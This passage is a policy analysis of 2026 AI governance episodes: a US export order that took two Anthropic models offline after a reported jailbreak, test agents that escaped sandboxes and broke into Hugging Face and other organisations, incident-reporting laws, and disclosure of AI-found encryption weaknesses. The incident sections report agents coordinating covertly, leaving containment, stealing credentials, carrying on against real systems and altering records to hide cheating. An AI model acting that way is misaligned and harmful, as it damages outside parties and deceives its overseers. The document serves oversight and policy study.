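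Still, some of Conner's evidence is weak. OpenAI's limited launch lasted 12 days and came before the framework existed, so it shows how the administration behaved in June rather than how the framework works. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to agree, since it sells to the government and already had a programme for giving defenders special access. But Altman's public complaint suggests that the company would have launched more widely if the government had not asked.

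The best test would be whether a company could refuse the review and release a covered model anyway without suffering consequences. Outsiders cannot tell whether any company has done so, because the White House has not disclosed which companies take part or which models are covered.

Conner's description fits the events of June well, but it is unclear whether it fits what has happened since August. If he is right, companies have the burdens of a licence without the usual protections, such as a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. There would also be little to prevent favouritism. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election while excluding the other party's. He has no evidence that anything like this has happened, but no published rule forbids it.

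He wants the government to keep the power to restrict a model, and he accepts that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he wants Congress to grant that power openly and for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This would make the scheme legally more like a licence, but a developer would know what the government could demand and could challenge a bad decision in court.

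## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models. Anthropic took both offline for everyone that evening. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

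Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with the same hacking ability but different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version, and only its safeguards kept the public from using that ability. Its classifiers blocked most requests related to hacking and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work.

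### From release to return

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the hours before the shutdown using accounts from officials and people close to the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of the return.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
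| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

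Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Mythos 5 went first to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of recipients "at any time". When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

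### How using a chatbot could count as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but this one covered every foreign person.

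The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a German engineer is working in San Francisco on a temporary visa and her employer shows her controlled technology, the law treats that as an export to Germany, even though the technology hasn't left the United States. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first allows licence requirements for items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The first power is an odd basis for a worldwide ban, since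 it concerns a short list of countries and the order applied equally to Canadians.

The harder legal question is what Anthropic exports when someone abroad uses Claude. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possible exports, which are the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights are the clearest export because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some of those needed to fix the flaw.

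Export rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might be covered. That would justify restricting such answers. Rozenshtein argues that to justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating access itself as an export "a considerable stretch". Commerce's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The deemed-export rule also does not cover the executable version of a program, even though people can reconstruct source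 code from it. This weakens a reply Commerce could make, that access counts as an export because distillation lets users copy some of a model's abilities.

The order's legal basis therefore looks weak as applied to ordinary users and much stronger as applied to engineers who handle the weights. One company sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until there is another order.

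### What each side disclosed

Officials gave several reasons for the order but never published their evidence. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The Trump adviser David Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Another source told Semafor that officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

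These problems need different remedies. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak, and could check its customers if it knew that a Chinese group might be among them. It could do little about the security of government systems except wait. The jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic had to guess which problem to solve.

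Anthropic disclosed more, in two stages. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, described a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. On 30 June, the company added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. By then it had tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

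Amazon's report is not public, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, the model had only done the kind of repair work that defenders need. She is well qualified to judge and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her to read the report.

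### What would have settled the matter

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had judged all models by one standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

Testers could have made a basic comparison with other public models within hours. Anthropic reported on the evening of the order that such models could find the flaws. But this comparison does not fully resolve the government's concern, because most capable models will find easy flaws, and their success does not show how much of Mythos 5's ability the jailbreak could unlock.

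A better test would apply the same jailbreak to flaws that Mythos 5 exploits far more often than other models do. Suppose Mythos 5 exploits 12 of 20 such flaws and Opus 4.8 exploits one. If the jailbroken Fable 5 also exploits one, the jailbreak gives attackers almost nothing new. If it exploits 11, the safeguards have failed. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe such a test. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own CAISI had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding would be stronger evidence if CAISI had published it itself.

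The two sides also had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale from 0 to 4. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) had already proposed similar criteria.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
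| How many kinds of harmful task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work in long autonomous tasks as well as single exchanges? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| How much effort turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak with no capability gain scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

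By Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would also score 0 or close to it. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the scale's most important criterion is the argument Anthropic had made in its own defence, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring. The same jailbreak will also score lower as competing models improve, because the baseline moves with them.

Besides a flaw's severity, a government also needs to know how quickly the developer can fix it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends considering whether a developer can patch a weakness when deciding how much to publish about it. The same applies when deciding whether to shut down a model, because there is much less reason to withdraw it if the developer can fix the flaw in a day. Anthropic's draft allows assessors to raise a severity score when no quick fix exists, but not to lower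 it when one does.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw. Sacks said the company refused to fix it, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The company's source said officials had demanded a shutdown without explaining the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked for a fix without giving Anthropic enough information to make one. Either way, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the order.

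The eventual fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other techniques attackers might try. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was apparently too pessimistic about the fix but right about its effect on defenders, because Anthropic admits that the classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce has not said whether it lifted the controls because of the classifier, Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation, or something else.

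### Who lost access

The order also disrupted the government's own work. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the parts of the NSA that lost the model included red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. A US official said their authority to use it came through Glasswing. If the aim was to restrict access to Mythos 5 while agencies strengthened their systems, taking it away from these teams was counterproductive.

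The order affected other defenders unevenly. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access Anthropic had promised it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Ordinary businesses also had to search their software for tools that automatically sent requests to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee or contractor using such a tool could create a deemed export.

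Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models remained available. Stamos's concern about precedent is more serious, because a developer that fears a shutdown might remove the abilities that defenders use.

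### The case for acting fast

The best argument for the order is that a government can lift a suspension later, whereas the damage from an attack may be permanent. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this reasoning as stopping the possible export first and judging the technical merits afterward. The warning also came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with an obvious interest in its success. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials also had reason to doubt the safeguards. CNAS notes that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days.

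This argument is too broad because it applies to almost any powerful model. Anthropic says that no company can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. That is a fair reason to be stricter with Anthropic, but it justifies withdrawing Fable 5 only if the jailbreak gives users abilities that those other models lack.

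Critics also suspected that the order had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's decision to drop the company. His reaction does not prove that Commerce acted because of that quarrel, but publishing its technical grounds would have been the best way to dispel the suspicion.

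The uncertainty justified pausing Fable 5 for a few days so that CAISI and Anthropic could examine Amazon's report together, but not an open-ended restriction on both models with no stated test for lifting it. Anthropic would have been wise to accept a short pause. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review because none was required.

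The episode may change what companies tell the government. Anthropic had worked with officials to test Fable 5 before release. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), a legal expert asked why another developer would cooperate after seeing the result. Kessler offered a possible answer when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". Fear of those tools may lead companies to submit models for review, but it gives engineers little reason to volunteer information about problems.

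Competitors also learned that a report to the White House can get a rival's product taken offline. At least five other companies had called officials about Fable 5 before the order. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members had agreed to share this kind of finding, but it is unclear whether Amazon used that channel. Anthropic has since opened a public channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and can warn other affected developers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons.

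## Escaped test agents and the rules for reporting incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and deciding what to do next. Nobody had told these agents to attack those organisations. It is still unclear whether any law required the companies to report the incidents.

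### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 real software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and agents that got stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left messages for one another on an internal server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

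Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family OpenAI was then releasing to the public, also took part.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were misusing the same server, but decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked the server offline, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and, on 6 July, told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July,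 and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies discovered that they were tracing the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

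A week after that first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The July statement does not mention the warnings from May and June, but the full report of 26 August describes them.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations.

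The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Claude generally treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an internal research model broke into an organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions against reading much into three cases.

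| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 11–13 July | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Company identified its models' role | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company told the victims | 20 July | 27 July, with one still to reach on 30 July |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies responded quickly once they understood what had happened, but they were slow to find out. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, and neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the response, which was already quick. Earlier discovery would have required better monitoring, and at OpenAI it would also have required staff to pass warnings to someone who understood them.

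OpenAI's description of its initial response and Anthropic's post both list the companies they notified. Neither mentions notifying a government.

### Would the law have required a report?

The table shows how the main reporting rules apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which did limited damage. The New York entries are based on Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the law.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US federal law |
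|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | No general duty for AI incidents |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None |
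| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state Department of Financial Services | None |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests | The office is to issue annual reports | None |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
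| Was the break-in reportable? | Disputed | No, according to a state official | No, because the law takes effect in January 2027 | No |

California has the most detailed answer. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
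- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*).

The agents at OpenAI injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for reporting the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide that they had cheated. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception probably would not apply. Whether the deception showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement.

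Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. He was probably right about the injury and damage tests. But he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its evidence of deception, so he may not have taken it into account. LawAI, which studies AI law, thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

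Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but that August asked California to strengthen it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. CalMatters (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that his order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

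A broader trigger would not by itself have warned other companies. California can share a report with its legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot request it. The legislators' copy may have trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025), and the state will not publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. Anthropic found its own break-ins because OpenAI had publicly described what happened. A confidential report to the state would not have had that effect unless officials had passed on the warning.

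Federal law does little to ensure that these incidents are reported. The 2023 duty to report on powerful models is no longer in force, and the testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks, but four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Even once that duty takes effect, it will fall on the victim, which may not know about the attack.

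### Does European law cover a test?

The EU's rules come closest to covering the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. If Anthropic's incidents were serious enough to count, its deadline would have been 29 July, a day before it told the public.

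The rules exempt "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not put on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test, and that an accident does not turn such a test into a real-world trial. The Commission could reply that Hugging Face's servers were real, and that the case for exempting a test is much weaker once the test harms outsiders. The Commission's better argument is that OpenAI was already releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, so an exemption for unreleased models should not cover it, although the research model did most of the damage.

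If the companies' reading is right, the law has a serious gap. It would apply fully to a model sold with its safeguards on, but not to a more capable one that a company runs internally with safeguards off.

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September it was also investigating reports that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, before the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report. So OpenAI was willing to file a report in at least one case, whatever its view of the exemption.

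Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. People familiar with the matter suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

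Both companies could also contest a fine for what they did in July, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after they had disclosed the break-ins. They would have a weaker case if they withheld information in the autumn. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers. The power to request information may prove more useful than the duty to report, because officials can use it after learning of an incident from the news.

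### Two proposals for a federal system

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposed a compulsory system in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). He modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically able person without security expertise find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. For example, if such a person used the model to break into a practice network, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours.

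The agency could then coordinate an emergency response and examine the model and the company's records. It could also require all relevant developers to improve their security, not only the company that had the incident. In July, an agency with this power could have told every developer to check whether its test environments were really offline.

Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. He notes that developers could in principle also write such cases for models used internally, and that extension looks essential after the events of 2026.

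U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, has compulsory and voluntary parts. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers in violation would have seven days to comply before facing penalties of at least $100,000 a day.

Incident reports would remain voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a public database and a system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report incidents confidentially. A safety incident would be any event that "materially increases" the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment.

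The Hugging Face break-in would easily fit that definition, but OpenAI would not have had to report it. The bill's compulsory part applies only when a company releases a model, so it would not have helped either. The bill's main advantage over California's system is its public database, which could spread warnings as OpenAI's announcement did.

### Would broad triggers produce too many reports?

The usual objection to rules like Ortega's is that they would produce too many trivial reports, a concern the Frontier Model Forum raised about near misses. Anthropic's review shows how a broad rule could produce more of them than any agency could use. If a law had required a report whenever a model under test could have reached the internet, Anthropic would have sent as many as 141,006 reports, of which six, or about one in 23,500, described a break-in.

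If the law required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, Anthropic would have sent three reports. OpenAI would have had to report access to Hugging Face, to a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, to a few accounts on other services and perhaps to the German website. An agency could read all of these reports in a day. This trigger is much broader than California's, which depends on injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It would still produce few reports because such access is still rare and fairly easy to recognise.

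The objection is stronger against Ortega's trigger. Taken literally, "any event which weakens a claim" could include each new jailbreak and every surprisingly good test score. The number of reports would also depend on how the developer wrote its case. A company that made precise claims would have to report often, while one that made vague claims could say that nothing had weakened them. The agency would need the power to reject vague cases and enough staff to sort the reports from precise ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early.

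Warner's bill, by contrast, defines incidents broadly but makes reporting voluntary, so embarrassing incidents are the most likely to go unreported. Duplicates are a smaller worry, since the bill would have NIST group reports of the same incident under a single identifier.

A trigger based on access to other people's systems also has a drawback, because the report comes only after the break-in. For a timely warning, an agency would need to be told when a model escapes its test environment, before it reaches anyone else. At OpenAI, a model escaped on 26 May, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert with full access to the system and let the test continue. Officials reading a short notice might well have made the same mistake.

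A sensible rule would therefore require prompt notice of any break-in and a regular summary of escapes that harmed nobody. The summary would at least show whether escapes were becoming more common, and officials could ask about any that looked worse than the company thought. Companies would need to be able to correct the prompt notice, since OpenAI was still adding basic facts a week after its first announcement.

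## Reporting a newly found capability: the 2026 cryptography findings

Most incident rules would not cover a developer's discovery that a model has a dangerous new ability nobody has misused yet, because those rules apply only after a model has caused trouble. Planned tests can also miss such an ability, because testers look for abilities that somebody thought of in advance. Codebreaking was not among the most common entries in the company frameworks that METR compared in 2025. Benchmarks for codebreaking are also hard to write, since a benchmark question normally needs a known answer and the worrying result is a weakness in encryption that nobody knew about.

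In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used their models to find weaknesses in encryption. They and the US government then had to decide whom to warn, how much to publish and whether the research should continue.

### A procedure proposed in 2024

Two years earlier, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, had proposed a procedure for such discoveries. "Dual-use" here means that an ability could do serious harm but might also help defenders. The procedure would work as follows:

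1. A finder, such as an AI developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, discovers the ability and sends evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. Some finders would have a legal duty to report and others would volunteer.
2. The coordinator sorts the reports and picks out the noteworthy ones.
3. It passes those to defenders, mainly working groups of government agencies. Each group has a lead agency, so that every type of risk has an owner.
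4. The defenders investigate and respond. Agencies can protect vulnerable systems, AI companies can add safeguards, and the firms that rent out computing power can tighten security and keep records.
5. The public learns of the ability only after defenders have had as much time as possible to prepare.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a sorting method equivalent to one that CISA uses for software flaws. An analyst answers a few set questions about each flaw, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it and how badly it could hurt the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from monitoring the flaw to acting at once. The advantage is that two analysts with the same facts should reach the same decision.

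Nobody has yet written such questions for AI capabilities, and experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues said that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to file too many reports if they fear being punished for not reporting, or too few if they are unsure whether the law would protect them when they report.

### Why a capability is not like a software flaw

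The proposal is loosely based on how security researchers disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately. The maker writes a patch, and the two agree on a date, often about 90 days away, when the researcher can publish the details. If the flaw affects many makers' products, a coordinator can warn them all at once.

A 90-day disclosure deadline works for software flaws because one company can fix the flaw and most fixes take weeks. A developer can't fix a capability in the same way. It can withhold its model or train it to refuse, but a competitor's next model may well acquire the same ability. Society has to protect itself in other ways, such as screening DNA orders or replacing old encryption. These can take years, so the deadline would expire long before the protections were in place.

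Secrecy is also harder to maintain. An attacker learns little from hearing only that someone has found a flaw in a large program, but once other developers hear that a model has found a weakness in a particular type of encryption, they all know that the search is worth the computing budget.

The cryptography case falls between the two. A weakness in an encryption method is a specific flaw, but it lies in the mathematics, so engineers have to replace the method instead of patching it. The model that found the weakness may also be able to find others. The companies therefore had two things to report: the weakness and the model's capability.

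### What the companies found

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create and, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve without the key. Two older families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so since 2024 NIST has been issuing standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

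| Announced in 2026 | Finding | Effect on encryption in use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic: a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an advance against a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES | None at the time | Published in detail |
| Early November | Google DeepMind: two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys | Limited to a legacy key size | Announced publicly |
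| 30 November | Anthropic: a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | None, because the attack needs far too much computing power | Published as research |
| 2 and 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately: weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the government | Existence only |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results, which came from Claude Mythos Preview. According to a November summary on the news site Digg, Google DeepMind's agents found the RSA weaknesses within weeks, guided by human experts. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that a newly formed group of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, checked the 30 November result.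 The group found that the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

The companies were open about methods that few people depended on and secretive about widely used ones. This is a sensible way to sort findings, but each company apparently used its own judgement rather than a rule they had agreed on beforehand.

Even a good sorting rule needs someone who can tell whether a finding is real. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it worked. The AES result was only a speed-up, which is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right thing. A coordinator who received a private report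 of a result like the AES one would need cryptographers on call, and few work outside universities, technology companies and the NSA.

### The warning of 2 December

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the Trump administration and the companies had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

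On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, supported the faster move.

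The two messages are compatible, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) treated them as a disagreement within the government. An adversary can record encrypted data now and read it later, and the NSA says that adversaries are already doing so. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file today that needs to stay private for 30 years. If an attack becomes practical in ten years, anyone who kept a copy can read the file for the last 20. The hospital therefore has good reason to change its encryption now, even though it faces no immediate threat.

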